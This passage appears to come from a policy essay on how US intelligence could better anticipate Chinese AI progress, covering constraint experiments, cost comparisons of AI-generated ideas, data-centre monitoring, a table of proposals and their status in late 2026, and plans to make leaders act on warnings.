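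Langan Riekhof and Lin also suggest giving scientists and engineers a rival's constraints and seeing what they can build. For Chinese AI, that could mean giving a team only the chips that Chinese companies can get. DeepSeek programmed its chips at a low level, a technique that engineers had known for decades but used less as computing power became cheap. An American team short of good chips might have rediscovered it. Such an experiment directly tests mirror-imaging, and it could also have helped in judging the Japanese oxygen torpedo.

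*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) calls for such experiments on a much larger scale. All three authors have ties to Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that would receive the work. They argue that American scientists' own research used to be a good guide to what rivals could do, but that nobody can now predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover without running the experiment. The first claim is too strong, because American experience led to badly wrong estimates of the Soviet bomb.

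Their argument about cost is stronger. They estimate that six experts might need a year and about $1 million to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 a thousand, or 30 cents each, AI would be worth using even if its ideas were about three million times less likely to work than the experts' idea. This applies only where a computer can check an answer cheaply, and a thousand ideas may turn out to be small variations on one.

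Monitoring chips and data centres is the closest modern equivalent of counting uranium. If a data centre draws 150 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, it holds about 100,000 chips. If those are older chips that do half as much work per watt, an analyst who assumes they are the newest kind will overestimate the data centre's computing power by a factor of two. Such figures measure China's computing power, but judging how good its models are takes tests like CAISI's.

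By December 2026 the United States had adopted only parts of this programme.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A centre for intelligence on foreign commercial technology | Not seeing | Apparently still a proposal, though a smaller office already existed in early 2025 |
| Easier contact between analysts and companies | Not seeing, estimating wrongly | Apparently still a proposal |
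| Regular published comparisons | Estimating wrongly | CAISI published several, but had stopped publishing its research by November |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Estimating wrongly | Export licences give partial information, and private researchers have mapped 207 Chinese AI data centres |

The public version of the March 2026 annual threat assessment gave no date for any AI capability, so it did not make up for the missing technology assessment. Ending CAISI's publications was a step backwards.

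### Getting leaders to act

None of these proposals would have helped much with Sputnik, because Eisenhower already had adequate warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore advise governments to prepare for surprises as well as predict them:

- *A devil's advocate for policy.* Intelligence agencies have long had people whose job is to challenge the prevailing analysis. A similar person among the decision makers would press them to prepare for events that seem unlikely.
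- *Response plans.* Officials would write and rehearse plans for particular surprises, such as a quantum computer that can break today's encryption.
- *Communication plans.* The government would decide in advance who will speak to the public and what they will say.
- *Reviews of inaction.* An inquiry after a surprise would ask why leaders ignored warnings and what the delay cost, as well as what analysts missed.

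All four address the failure to act on warnings, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Richard Betts's doubts about devil's advocates apply here too, since moving one closer to the leader does not make the leader listen. The case for a communication plan is stronger, because preparing the public, as the White House could have done before Sputnik, takes very little effort.

Response plans are most useful when a surprise leaves little time to think. The new channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting serious AI incidents could become part of such a plan if the two governments agree on how to respond to an alert.

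Late adoption is the failure with the fewest remedies. Generous and colleagues say that American defence organisations can hardly use the most powerful AI models for many important tasks, because they lack computing infrastructure and buy things too slowly. They recommend closer partnerships with AI companies. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to build an AI platform for research at its laboratories. That may give scientists better tools, but it does not change how the armed forces buy weapons. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, so a defence could arrive years after a laboratory discovers a new threat, even if AI cuts the time to discover it to a week.
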